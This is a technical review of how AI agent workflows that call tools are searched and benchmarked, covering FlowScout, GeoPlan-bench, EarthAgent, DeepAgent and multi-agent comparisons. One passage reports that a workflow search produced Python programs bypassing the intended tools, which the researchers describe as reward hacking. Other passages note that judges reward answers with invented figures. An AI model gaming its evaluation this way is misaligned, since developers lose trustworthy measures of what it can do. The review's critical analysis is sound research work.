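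The skeleton records only where tool calls happen, not which tools are called. The executor model picks each tool and its arguments at run time, so the same workflow can run with a different set of tools. However, a position mined from alignment calls doesn't guarantee an alignment call. The executor could choose the haze correction twice, and the graph would still be valid.

#### Scoring the calls and the answer

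FlowScout translates the graph into Python, runs it on past questions and records what goes into and out of each node. It then compares the tool calls with the validated log. For one question, tool correctness is

TC = L ÷ max(K, K̂),

where K is the number of calls in the reference log and K̂ is the number in the workflow's run. L is the length of their longest common subsequence, meaning the longest list of calls that appears in both in the same order, with other calls allowed in between. Two calls match only if they have the same tool name and the same arguments.

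The five-call version of the burned-area question shows how this works.

| Position | Reference log | Workflow's run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch July image | Fetch July image |
| 2 | Fetch August image | Compute July burn index |
| 3 | Compute July burn index | Fetch August image |
| 4 | Compute August burn index | Detect ships in August image |
| 5 | Map the change | Compute August burn index |
| 6 | – | Map the change |

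The run contains all five reference calls, but the August fetch and the July burn index are in the opposite order, so the common subsequence can include only one of them, and L = 4. The run has six calls, so TC = 4/6, or 0.67. F1, which ignores order, would be 0.91 on the same calls.

The run should lose points for the unnecessary ship detection but not for the change of order. Without the ship detection, the run would be completely correct and still score only 4/5, or 0.80. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can penalize valid alternatives. A user could reduce the problem by putting independent calls into a standard order in both logs before comparing them.

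A wrong argument in one call can also cause wrong arguments in later calls. Suppose a run follows the reference order but fetches the image for 2 August instead of 1 August. If the file names include the date, the calls for the August burn index and the change map will also have wrong arguments. Only two calls then match, and TC falls to 0.40.

For the final answer, a model judge gives scores from 0 to 1 for correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity. Their average is the execution score, ES. The search averages TC and ES over all the questions and combines them into one reward:

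R = ½ × (TC + ES).

If the run in the table had an ES of 0.90, its reward would be 0.78. A workflow that calls no tools has a TC of zero, so its reward can't exceed 0.5, however good its report sounds. The reward therefore directly steers the search toward workflows that make real calls.

The judge's score is less strict. A clear, complete and relevant report with the wrong number of hectares could get 0 for correctness and 1 for everything else, giving an ES of 0.75. Checking numerical answers against a tolerance would be safer.

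#### Editing the graph

The optimizer model reads the calls, answers and node records from the optimization set and proposes changes. It can:

- add, remove or replace a node;
- reconnect the edges that carry data;
- add or change a condition, a parallel branch or a retry loop;
- rewrite the prompt of a model call.

AFlow calls for one modification at a time, which makes results easier to interpret, but FlowScout's optimizer may combine several edits when the problems are connected. For example, a new radar branch is useless without a condition that activates it.

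One travel workflow the search produced uses a model call to check whether the results so far cover the whole request. A user asked for the distance between two cities and for hotels in one of them. The first two tool calls returned only distances, so the check activated an optional branch that searched for hotels.

#### Choosing what to edit next

FlowScout's tree search is closer to the ordinary Monte Carlo method than AFlow's. Each workflow can have up to three children. The program starts at the root and expands the first workflow it reaches that has fewer than three. If a workflow already has three children, the program moves to the child with the highest value of

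Score = Q + λ√(ln(C_parent + 1) ÷ (C_child + 1)).

Q is the child's mean reward, and the two C's are visit counts. The second term is larger for children that the search has visited less often. A child with no visits gets an infinite score, though the program runs each new child as soon as it creates it. The program lowers λ as the search goes on, so it explores widely at first and later concentrates on the workflows with the best rewards.

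Suppose a parent has six visits and three children. The paper doesn't give λ's values, so the two values in the table are only illustrations.

| Child | Mean reward | Visits | Score when λ = 0.5 | Score when λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 3 | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.62 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.40 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

Early in the search, the program would choose B, which has a decent reward and only one visit. Later it would choose A.

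After each run, FlowScout adds the new reward to every workflow on the path back to the root, whereas AFlow updates only the immediate parent. A workflow's Q therefore reflects its descendants' performance as well as its own. FlowScout uses the validation set only to decide which workflow to return and when to stop. The search ends after 30 iterations, or earlier if the best validation score hasn't improved for five in a row.

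Hao and colleagues found that the resulting workflows matched the reference tool calls more closely than ReAct did, though they took longer to run.

### What the user has to supply

A developer using FlowScout needs past questions that resemble future ones. The smallest of the four collections in the published test, for weather tools, had 83 questions for optimization, 33 for validation and 50 for testing. Rare cases need special attention because the miner looks for the most common procedure. If only two logs out of a hundred use radar, the first workflow may have no radar branch. The search may not add one either, because it would do little to raise the average score across all the questions.

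Each question also needs a validated tool log. The log can come from a person's demonstration or an agent's successful run, so a team without logs could start by running a ReAct agent and having an expert check its calls. Checking only the final answer isn't enough, because a run can reach the right answer with a useless extra call, and the search would then reward workflows for copying that call. Hao and colleagues warn that noisy records can harm both the mining and the later edits. Their test questions needed at most six tool calls, so it is unclear how well the method would handle the full ten-call version of the burned-area task.

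The reference answers must stay correct for the whole search. The answer to "How much has the fire grown since last week?" changes every day, but replacing "since last week" with two fixed dates keeps it constant. If a tool's data changes over time, using a saved copy keeps the scores comparable.

Finally, the tools must be safe to run thousands of times. With the weather collection, every candidate runs on 116 questions. If the search didn't stop early, thirty candidates and the starting workflow would make 3,596 runs. A task with the same number of questions but ten tool calls per run would take nearly 36,000 calls. Reading a public image archive that often might exceed its usage limits, though saving each response and reusing it for identical requests would help.

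Tools that change something need stronger safeguards. Hu, Lu and Clune ran all ADAS-generated code in isolated containers, which protect the host computer. But if the code can access a real service, a container won't stop it from sending an email or making a purchase. During a search, a developer should replace these tools with test versions that accept the same arguments and return realistic responses, including errors.

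## Comparing tool plans without running them: the GeoPlan-bench study

Scoring a list of tools takes much less computation than running them. Li and colleagues used this method to compare chain-of-thought, ReAct, plan-then-execute, debate and AFlow on the same satellite-image tasks. Each design received a question and returned a sequence of tool names, which a program compared with a reference. All the designs ran on GPT-4o mini. EarthAgent, which the researchers had structured themselves around expert knowledge of the field, scored best. Debate came second, and AFlow chose tools only slightly better than a single chain of thought.

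### Questions written backwards from tool paths

Li and colleagues started with solutions and had models write questions to fit them:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro picks tools for one field, such as disaster management, and draws a graph of which tools depend on which.
2. The researchers extract paths through the graph, each running from a starting tool to a final one.
3. GPT-4o mini imagines a scenario and fills in every tool's arguments, such as a place and a date.
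4. GPT-4o mini writes a one-sentence question for the path to answer, without naming any data source, method or tool.

The path then serves as the reference solution. This process produced 1,907 questions. Filters removed 306 that had strayed from their field, 241 whose paths didn't match the intended difficulty, and 116 near-duplicates. The remaining 1,244 questions covered seven fields, with 561 simple, 441 medium and 242 complex. AFlow's search used 248 of them, leaving 996 for testing.

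Working backwards from a tool path avoids paying an expert to solve each task, but a model can write a question that the path doesn't answer. One question asks which Manhattan neighbourhoods have the worst access to public green space. The steps in its reference path are searching the web, recommending a satellite, downloading an image and extracting the image's metadata, and none of them measures green space. Every design except AFlow chose the tool for evaluating green-space distribution, but this earned no credit because the reference path doesn't include that tool.

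### Three ways to score a plan

The first measure is key-tool F1, the variant introduced with the burned-area example. It counts only the tools that a judge model labels as essential, and it ignores their order.

Path similarity does take order into account. It measures how much editing would turn the plan into the reference. Inserting or deleting a tool costs

1 + (d + αr)/2,

where d is the number of tools that directly follow this one in the combined dependency graph, divided by the highest such number for any tool. PageRank, r, is higher for a tool that other important tools lead to, and α sets its weight. Replacing one tool with another costs 1 minus the similarity of their names and descriptions. The program finds the cheapest set of edits, divides its cost by a maximum, and subtracts the result from 1.

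These penalties give more weight to generic steps. Leaving out the image crop carries a penalty of 1.50, while leaving out the coastal-erosion assessment carries one of 1.07, even if the question is about erosion. Plan length also matters a great deal, because replacing a tool normally carries a smaller penalty than inserting or deleting one. For a question about land lost from the bluffs at Half Moon Bay, the reference plan has four tools. ReAct's plan also had four, none of them in the reference, and scored 0.75. Debate's plan had seven, including the coastal-erosion assessment from the reference, and scored 0.54.

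For the third measure, a judge sees two designs' plans for the same question, without the reference, and decides which is more complete. The results feed into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If designs A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After each comparison, A's rating changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings change.

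The judge's instructions are to check whether a plan covers everything and whether important steps are missing. They don't mention useless steps, so a long plan has an advantage. The prompt also has a slot for each design's name next to its plan, so the judge may have known which plans came from EarthAgent.

### The results

| Design | Key recall | Key precision | Key F1 | Path similarity | Elo rating |
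|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 981 |
| ReAct | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 963 |
| Plan-then-execute | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 974 |
| Debate | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 1,031 |
| AFlow | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 993 |
| EarthAgent | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 1,068 |

If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 0.3, an average over 996 tasks would typically vary by only about 0.01 depending on which tasks were sampled. Chain-of-thought, plan-then-execute and AFlow are then too close on F1 to rank with confidence, but debate is clearly ahead of all three. Debate also used more computation. It made ten model calls, compared with one for chain-of-thought, because three debaters each wrote a plan and revised it twice before a judge wrote the final plan.

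Debate's rating is 38 points above AFlow's, so its expected score against AFlow is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−38/400)), or about 0.55. This means debate should win about 55% of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. EarthAgent's 106-point lead over ReAct corresponds to about 65%.

This conversion assumes that the ratings had settled. Li and colleagues don't give K or say whether ratings carry over between tasks. If every design starts each task at 1,000 and K is 32, a common value in chess, a design that wins all five of its comparisons finishes at only about 1,073. EarthAgent's 1,068 would then mean that it won nearly every time, and debate would have beaten AFlow much more often than 55% of the time. EarthAgent's rating barely changes between simple, medium and complex tasks, which looks more like an average over many short contests than one long-running rating.

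### Why AFlow's plans look right but miss key tools

AFlow ties with EarthAgent for the best path similarity, yet its plans include only 39% of the key tools. One of its best-scoring plans shows how this can happen. For a question about how dominant urban land is within 10 km of downtown Los Angeles, the reference plan downloads an image, corrects its position, corrects for the atmosphere, removes clouds, classifies land cover, assesses the urbanization level and writes a report. AFlow's plan is identical except that it runs a general statistical analysis instead of the urbanization assessment.

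| Design | Tools in plan | Includes urbanization assessment | Path similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 7 | Yes | 0.87 |
| ReAct | 3 | No | 0.44 |
| Plan-then-execute | 3 | Yes | 0.51 |
| Debate | 10 | No | 0.68 |
| AFlow | 7 | No | 0.97 |
| EarthAgent | 17 | Yes | 0.54 |

Most of the reference is preparation, so a plan can score 0.97 even if it omits the tool made for the question. AFlow's key recall here is 0.67 if the judge counts only the download, the land-cover map and the urbanization assessment as key, and zero if it counts only the urbanization assessment.

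(AFlow's plan might still work in this case. A land-cover map and some statistics are enough to calculate the share of built-up land.)

Other omissions are harder to justify. For a question about earthquake damage to individual buildings and early recovery in Humboldt County, AFlow planned a general damage assessment and a crop-health check but left out the tools for outlining buildings, assessing earthquake damage and tracking recovery.

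#### The workflow that the search found

The code and prompts in the supplement explain much of this. The search, which cost about $44, produced a workflow of six model calls:

1. Write a list of tools.
2. Refine the list.
3. Add any essential tools that are missing.
4. Choose the most consistent of the three lists so far.
5. Correct the chosen list against a set of rules.
6. Tidy the format.

The fourth call resembles a majority vote, but the second and third lists are revisions of the first, so they probably repeat many of its mistakes.

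The rules in the fifth call require every remote-sensing task to include the image download, position correction, atmospheric correction and cloud removal, in that order. The list must end with formatting the data or writing a report. Over the 996 test tasks, AFlow's plans used each of the two corrections 996 times, cloud removal 996 times and the download 998 times. The optimizer had in effect written a template that left two or three steps open in the middle.

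The template suits questions that need a clean image, but AFlow applied it to everything. When asked for the safest evacuation route between two points in Mountain View, AFlow planned to download and clean a satellite image, then call two tools that don't exist. One of them was for identifying evacuation routes, although the tool list contains a real evacuation planner.

AFlow's executor model may have known about only 15 of the 104 available tools. The prompt for the workflow's first call names those 15, and none of its printed prompts has a slot for the full list, whereas the prompts for chain-of-thought, plan-then-execute and debate do. The supplement prints AFlow's plans for twenty tasks, and every tool in them is either one of the 15 or made up. The ten tools AFlow used most across the whole test are also among the 15. Li and colleagues state that every design received the same tools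 and descriptions, but nothing in the printed prompts or plans shows that AFlow received the other 89.

AFlow's scores by field fit this explanation. The prompt names two farming tools and no geology tools. On simple farming tasks, its F1 was 0.59, slightly above debate's 0.57. On simple earth-science tasks, it was 0.23, compared with 0.72 for debate.

AFlow's low recall may therefore come mostly from a missing tool list, which a person could easily add to the prompt. That makes the result a poor guide to what a well-configured search could do. The omission is still a weakness of this particular search, because the optimizer had up to twenty rounds to improve the prompts and its final prompt left out most of the tools.

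#### The score that the search maximized

A search can only improve what its score measures. If AFlow's score was path similarity, a template of common steps was a sensible result, and its poor key recall mainly shows that the researchers chose the wrong target. If the score was key F1, the poor recall means that the search itself failed.

The supplement gives the number of rounds and validation runs and lists metrics among the inputs, but doesn't identify which metric the search used. The project's code page, earth-insights' *GeoPlan Benchmark*, doesn't identify it either. It lists the three kinds of measure and keeps AFlow's training tasks in a separate folder from the test tasks. AFlow's high path similarity is some evidence for the first explanation, but the missing tool list could produce the same pattern. Running the search again with the full tool list, once for each score, would distinguish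 the two explanations.

### EarthAgent's layers

EarthAgent is unrelated to Earth-Agent, the ReAct-style system tested on EarthBench. Li and colleagues sorted its tools into three layers, so that if tool i must come before tool j, then

layer(i) ≤ layer(j).

The bottom layer has two specialists, one for fetching data and one for preparing it. The middle layer has six for analysing images, such as an object detector and a change detector. The top layer has nine that draw conclusions, most of them for a particular field. Each specialist is a model with its own job description and a short list of tools.

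The model picks specialists from the top layer down, choosing one from the top, one to three from the middle, and one or two from the bottom. Its prompt at each step includes its earlier choices. The specialists then work from the bottom up, each layer using the output of the one below. For the burned-area question, the model might pick the disaster specialist, the change detector, and both bottom-layer specialists. Image correction would always come before change detection because it belongs to a lower layer. Working from the bottom up doesn't set an order within a layer or prevent useless steps. For example, EarthAgent's 17-tool plan for Los Angeles includes monitoring deforestation and assessing air quality.

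The researchers removed the layers and tested the system on 70 tasks. Key F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.39, about the level of a single model, and key recall fell from 0.66 to 0.37. Path similarity fell only from 0.66 to 0.63, so the layers helped much more with choosing tools than with arranging them. The supplement doesn't describe what replaced the layers. If removing the layers also removed the specialists' short tool lists, those lists could account for much of the gain, since Xu and colleagues found that long lists tend to lower accuracy. Testing the short lists without the layers would help show which matters.

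Li and colleagues also ran EarthAgent with nine different models, and F1 stayed between 0.58 and 0.64. GPT-5 scored 0.64, only 0.02 more than GPT-4o mini. The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters little because the layers do most of the reasoning. But flawed reference plans could also keep the scores close, since no model could predict that a question about green space calls for image metadata.

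### How far the ranking can be trusted

Li and colleagues built both GeoPlan-bench and EarthAgent, the design that scored highest on it, and the two have a lot in common. Each of the benchmark's seven fields has at least one matching specialist in EarthAgent's top layer. The prompt that generates the dependency graphs specifies a complete process from data acquisition to the output of results, the same order as EarthAgent's layers. None of the other hand-written designs had this knowledge built in. A fairer comparison would be with a single chain-of-thought prompt that describes the three stages and groups the tools under them. Without that comparison, EarthAgent's lead is better evidence for writing domain knowledge into a workflow than for using many agents.

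ReAct's last place is little evidence of how it performs with real tools, because the model had to invent the tools' results. Its instructions were to invent results that would help solve the problem, so it would never produce, for example, a downloaded image covered in cloud.

Scoring against a single reference path also penalizes some reasonable plans. ReAct's plans query a database 565 times, compared with five times in the reference paths. If a database already held the answer, looking it up would be quicker than calculating it from images. The benchmark has no real database, so nobody can say which queries would have worked.

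Later scores on the benchmark need similar care. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoForge*, report a key recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.77 for a system that stores lessons from completed tasks and reuses them. Perfect recall is surprising because some references contain steps that the question gives no reason to take. GeoForge may have learned patterns in the benchmark's reference paths, which would raise its scores without necessarily making it better at analysing images. Its Elo rating of 1,101 is listed beside unchanged ratings for the older designs. Adding a strong system to a shared contest would lower the other ratings, so GeoForge's rating probably isn't comparable with theirs.

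#### When the tools run

None of the three measures checks a tool's arguments, so a burned-area plan that fetches images for the wrong dates gets the same score as a correct one. Dai, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Multi-Agent Systems Are Training-free Context-aware Earth Observers*, argue that satellite-analysis agents fail mostly at this level of detail. A sensible plan can still use images with different resolutions or coordinate systems, and the tools may finish without an error.

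GeoEvolver tries several versions of each plan with real tools and records what worked. On EarthBench with GPT-4o, it matched the reference tools less closely than Earth-Agent did, scoring 62.7% versus 66.9% for using the right tools in any order and 37.5% versus 47.5% for matching the exact sequence. However, it answered 65.6% of the questions correctly, compared with Earth-Agent's 44.9%. With GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, GeoEvolver also had lower scores on every tool-matching measure but higher accuracy.

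Better tool matching usually accompanied more correct answers when Xiao and colleagues compared GeoForge with GeoEvolver on the same benchmark. With three of the four models that both systems used, GeoForge had better any-order tool matching and answered more questions correctly. With GPT-4o, it matched more of the reference tools (78.9% against 62.7%) but answered fewer questions correctly (58.0% against 65.6%).

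Dai and colleagues also tested AFlow and EarthAgent with real tools. AFlow answered 30.2% of questions correctly and EarthAgent 15.9%, reversing EarthAgent's clear lead in the comparison of plans. The percentages fit a sample of only about 64 questions, with 19 correct answers for AFlow and 10 for EarthAgent, so luck could explain part of the gap. The researchers ran both systems as baselines for their own, which scored 76.6%.

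One remedy is to ignore the plan and check its output. *GISAgentBench* (2026) does this for 349 mapping and spatial-analysis tasks, based on questions that practitioners had asked online. Each task comes with a runnable reference solution and the exact file expected as output. An agent can use any method to produce the file, and a program compares its contents with those of the expected file, within set tolerances.

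## Comparing designs when the tools are called

GeoPlan-bench scores a plan before any tool runs, so errors such as a wrong date or a failed download don't affect the score. Once the tools run, the agent also has to choose arguments, handle errors and turn the results into an answer. The test of FlowScout, the search method whose workflows contain tool calls, compares it with ReAct and AFlow under these conditions.

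### FlowScout on four ToolBench domains

Hao and colleagues tested the designs on the finance, sports, travel and weather tools from ToolBench, a collection of requests that need remote services. GPT-4o mini ran every design. Both searches used GPT-4o as the optimizer and had the same past questions to learn from. The table shows average execution scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Domain | Test questions | ReAct | AFlow | FlowScout |
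|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 280 | 0.611 | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| Sports | 152 | 0.642 | 0.601 | 0.694 |
| Travel | 130 | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.753 |
| Weather | 50 | 0.638 | 0.565 | 0.770 |
| Average of the domains | | 0.627 | 0.617 | 0.738 |

AFlow scores higher than ReAct in finance and travel and lower in sports and weather. ReAct's higher average depends on giving the four domains equal weight. If every question counts equally, the two are practically tied, at 0.624 for AFlow and 0.623 for ReAct.

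AFlow's workflows made no real tool calls. The executor model could read the tools' documentation, but no service returned any data. The model may have recalled some correct answers from memory, such as the distance between two cities, but it couldn't have recalled a current share price or a weather forecast.

Lenient scoring helps explain the tie. A model judge assigns the execution scores, and it can give 0.75 to a clear and complete answer with invented figures, which is higher than the average score of either AFlow or ReAct. The tie therefore doesn't establish that AFlow works as well as ReAct for someone who needs live data.

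FlowScout's lead has more support because the researchers also compared its tool calls with validated logs. It averaged 0.75 on tool correctness, which requires the right tools and arguments in the right order, while ReAct averaged 0.39. However, FlowScout's search had optimized for this measure, and ReAct had learned nothing from the logs. In the weather domain, ReAct scored only 0.19 on tool correctness but 0.64 for its answers. It either found other valid ways to use the tools or received good scores from the judge without good data.

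The search also needed a good starting point. In the finance domain, the procedure mined from past logs scored 0.21 before any search. Thirty rounds of search from an empty workflow reached 0.56, below ReAct's score. Mining and search together reached 0.73 after about 15 hours. A variant that kept only the three best candidates at each step matched the tool logs slightly better than the full method, but its answers scored 0.53.

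FlowScout's workflows took 22.8 seconds per question on average, compared with 11.4 for ReAct. Much of FlowScout's time went to separate model calls for planning, checking and writing. AFlow's workflows took 18.4 seconds even though they never waited for a tool.

### New tools and other models

In the finance domain, Hao and colleagues replaced all 341 tools with others that do similar jobs and used new questions to match. In separate tests, they kept the original tools but changed the model that ran the workflow.

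| Condition | ReAct | AFlow | FlowScout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools, GPT-4o mini | 0.611 | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| New tools, GPT-4o mini | 0.605 | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| Original tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.568 | 0.516 | 0.722 |
| Original tools, Qwen3-32B | 0.390 | 0.464 | 0.724 |

FlowScout stayed ahead in every condition, but the new tools cut its lead over ReAct from 0.12 to 0.07. Its workflows can handle the new tools because the model picks each tool at run time. Since each new tool had a counterpart among the old ones, the test resembles switching to another data provider. It gives little evidence about a new kind of task.

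ReAct's drop with DeepSeek-V3.2 is odd because that model is newer and generally stronger than GPT-4o mini. The ReAct program may have suited GPT-4o mini's way of formatting tool calls. If so, some of FlowScout's lead with the other two models comes from a ReAct baseline that fits them poorly.

### Consistency over repeated runs

To measure reliability, Hao and colleagues ran each design ten times on 50 questions from each domain and calculated the coefficient of variation of the execution scores. FlowScout's average coefficient was 62% lower than ReAct's and 28% lower than AFlow's, which implies that AFlow's scores varied roughly half as much as ReAct's (0.38 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 0.53).

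This fits the idea that fixing more of the procedure makes results steadier. However, AFlow's task was easier because it didn't involve choosing tools or recovering from failed calls. The coefficient also overstates FlowScout's advantage over AFlow. It divides the spread of scores by their mean, so a higher average lowers it even when the spread is the same. In the travel domain, FlowScout's coefficient was 8% below AFlow's, about what its higher average alone would produce.

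*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) looked at where the variation arises. Six models each attempted 19 office-style tasks ten times, in a loop that let them call tools until they had an answer. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences between attempts came from the models.

The measure of tool order compares every pair of runs:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tool list into the other) ÷ (length of the longer list).

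If one burned-area run makes the five expected calls and another adds a ship-detection call, their similarity is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The average similarity in the experiment was 0.87. Arguments varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69. The final wording matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons, so an automatic test that requires identical text would nearly always fail.

Model-task combinations with a tool-order similarity of at least 0.90 gave correct results 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest. Argument consistency had no clear relationship with correctness. Yagubyan suggests treating inconsistent tool order as a warning sign, since a developer can detect it without an answer key.

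The scoring rules partly explain this pattern. A run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, so runs that varied by skipping one failed automatically. Arguments only had to match broad patterns, such as the right email address. In the burned-area question, a wrong date would change the number of hectares but not the tool order.

Vague requests, such as asking for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, made behaviour less stable. Argument overlap was 0.52 for these requests, compared with 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. This gap was larger than the differences between models, so rewriting an unclear request may improve consistency more than changing the model.

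Yagubyan also found that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring those steps. But the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls and the easy ones two, so there were few later steps where runs could diverge.

### Tasks with a stable order of steps

A fixed workflow should do best when the same steps solve every question. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested hand-written designs on 19 tasks, including financial reports, medical records, tax returns and customer service. They wrote a fixed workflow for each task and gave the same tools to two designs that plan at run time. One was ReAct, and the other wrote a complete program of tool calls for each question before running any of it.

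Many of the tools were model calls that received only part of the information. The workflows for seven of the tasks also used ordinary tools, such as a calculator or a records database. All the designs ran on DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Design | Average score, all 19 tasks | Average score, 7 tasks with ordinary tools | Cost per 100 questions, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 64% | 70% | $0.70 |
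| ReAct | 56% | 56% | $1.66 |
| Whole plan for each question | 49% | 47% | $0.90 |
| One model call, no tools | 47% | 33% | $0.44 |

The fixed workflow beat ReAct on 12 of the 19 tasks. Its largest lead was on questions about company accounts, where it scored 75% and ReAct 32%. On US income tax it scored 50% and ReAct 15%. The forms largely determine the steps of a tax calculation, so a model gains little from deciding what to do next after each step. Writing the whole plan first also beat ReAct on the tax task, scoring 43%.

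Customer service is different because the next step depends on what the customer replies. On a set of 54 retail conversations, ReAct scored 56% and the fixed workflow 52%, a gap of two conversations. A design that wrote the whole plan first scored only 15%. The fixed workflow did nearly as well as ReAct because one of its steps had a model read the situation and choose among several prepared variants.

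These results also reflect how much work went into each design. The researchers tuned the fixed workflows on development examples over about six weeks, while ReAct ran with a default prompt built from the task description. ReAct's tool calls often failed because of errors that further tuning might have fixed. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the value of writing task knowledge into a workflow than for a limit of ReAct.

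Tools didn't help on every task. Without them, the researchers' hand-tuned single prompt, which gave the model room to reason, matched ReAct's 56% average at less than a third of the cost. But it scored zero on the medical records task because it had no access to the records.

#### Letting a model write the workflow

Kumar and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro write workflows and revise them after reading failed cases. On eight of the tasks, the best combination of learned workflow and learned tools averaged 76%, compared with 55% for the hand-written versions.

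Three of those tasks account for most of the gain. For these, the search produced ordinary Python programs that worked without calling a model, and accuracy reached 100% on two kinds of scheduling puzzle. On the other five tasks, the average rose only from 64% to 67%. The researchers discuss the Python solutions as a form of reward hacking because they bypass the tools the designer meant the workflow to use. Most of these solutions still worked on new questions. A developer might welcome such a program, but it extracts facts by matching text patterns and could break if users phrase their questions differently.

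Even the smaller gain may be overstated, because the reported accuracy comes from the round that did best on the evaluation examples. The selection of tasks also left out any that require outside tools, so the results don't show how well a model would write a workflow for the burned-area question.

### ReAct, code and planning on the same models

The choice between general patterns matters less when nobody has written a task-specific workflow. *DeepAgent* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ReAct, the plan-first prompt Plan-and-Solve, and CodeAct on five tool-use benchmarks. In CodeAct, the model writes each action as Python code, so one action can make several calls and process their results. The table gives each model's average success rate across the five benchmarks for two models with 32 billion parameters, one of which, QwQ, was trained to reason at length.

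| Model and tools | ReAct | CodeAct | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, correct tools supplied | 43.0% | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| QwQ, correct tools supplied | 52.6% | 55.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, tools to be found | 20.4% | 23.0% | 21.6% |
| QwQ, tools to be found | 26.4% | 29.7% | 26.4% |

Changing the pattern moved the average score by about three points, while changing the model moved it by eight to ten points when agents were given the correct tools. Every score fell by roughly half when agents had to find the tools in a large collection.

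CodeAct had the best average in every row, but it wasn't best on every task. On ToolHop, whose questions need three to seven calls, it came last with both models when the correct tools were supplied. The ranking can also depend on the model. In AlfWorld, the text game of household tasks, ReAct was the worst of the three patterns with Qwen2.5 (60%) and the best with QwQ (82%).

The timing of the tool search made a larger difference than the choice between ReAct and Plan-and-Solve. A program can search the tool collection once, before the model starts, or let the model search whenever it needs something. On four benchmarks, searching during the task raised ReAct's average from 22.4% to 28.0% and Plan-and-Solve's from 24.2% to 28.5%. A model often can't tell that it needs a particular tool until it has seen an earlier result.

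DeepAgent, the researchers' own system, lets QwQ reason continuously, search for tools as it goes and compress its history when it gets long. Before extra training, it averaged 68.7% with the correct tools supplied. A second model summarized long tool results and wrote the compressed history, so the score can't be attributed to the looser procedure alone.

One result casts further doubt on ToolBench as a measure of tool use. With Qwen2.5, ReAct succeeded on 41% of the ToolBench tasks when it had the correct tools and on 55% when it had to find them among more than 16,000, even though its agreement with the reference tool calls fell from 65% to 21%.

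### Single-agent and multi-agent workflows under one protocol

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with six published multi-agent designs, which the researchers rebuilt on one shared program. Every design used GPT-4.1, the same scoring and the same step limits. The researchers ran ten benchmarks three times, with 3,302 questions per run. They also ran GAIA once, on 165 tasks that require web research, reading files and other tool use.

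| Workflow | Accuracy, ten benchmarks | Tokens per question | Accuracy, GAIA | Tokens per GAIA task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 24,000 | 37.6% | 460,000 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 | 36.4% | 1,574,000 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 | 38.2% | 1,887,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 | 37.0% | 415,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 9,000 | 46.7% | 332,000 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 8,000 | 39.4% | 469,000 |
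| AutoGen | 67.9% | 12,000 | 35.8% | 383,000 |

EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts through a search, was the only design to beat the single agent on the ten benchmarks, and it did so in all three runs. About two-thirds of its extra correct answers came from one collection of reasoning puzzles, without which its lead shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.2. The ten benchmarks also barely test tool choice, because nine of them allowed only Python.

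On GAIA, where tool choice matters much more, EvoAgent's lead disappeared. Jarvis solved the most tasks, 77 to the single agent's 62. It plans the subtasks, assigns and runs them, and writes up the results, much like plan-then-execute. The other five designs finished within three tasks of the single agent. When Fu and colleagues repeated GAIA with Qwen3-32B, all six multi-agent designs did worse than the single agent, Jarvis by five points. One run with each model is too little evidence to recommend Jarvis.

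Discussion also lost correct answers in ChatEval, where agents with different roles discuss an answer. On 371 grade-school maths problems, the discussion changed 36 of the first agent's answers from right to wrong and corrected only 6 wrong ones. In at least one case, the right answer was still in the agents' messages but didn't reach the final output.

#### A workflow generated at run time

Fu and colleagues also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same GAIA tasks, with GPT-4.1 in place of its usual model. It could create new agents during a task and assign them roles such as planner, solver and verifier. It solved 110 of the 165 tasks, or 66.7%, and used about 53,000 tokens per task, far fewer than any other design.

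The tools, time limits and batching all differed, so the researchers present this as a separate case study, and the result can't show that generating a workflow at run time caused the improvement. Claude Code also solved more of the hardest GAIA tasks (69%) than of the easiest (60%), which needs explaining, as no other GPT-4.1 design passed 27% on the hardest. GAIA's validation answers are public, so anyone repeating the test should check that neither the web search nor the task files expose them.

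A better model can produce a similar gain without a new workflow. With GLM-5, the ordinary single agent solved about 65% of the GAIA tasks.

### Parallel parts and long dependent sequences

Averages over many benchmarks can hide large effects in opposite directions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four team designs on six benchmarks that require repeated tool use. In the independent design, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without voting. In the centralized design, a coordinator assigns and checks work. In the decentralized design, agents debate. The hybrid design combines a coordinator with direct messages between agents. The table averages results from up to nine models.

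| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
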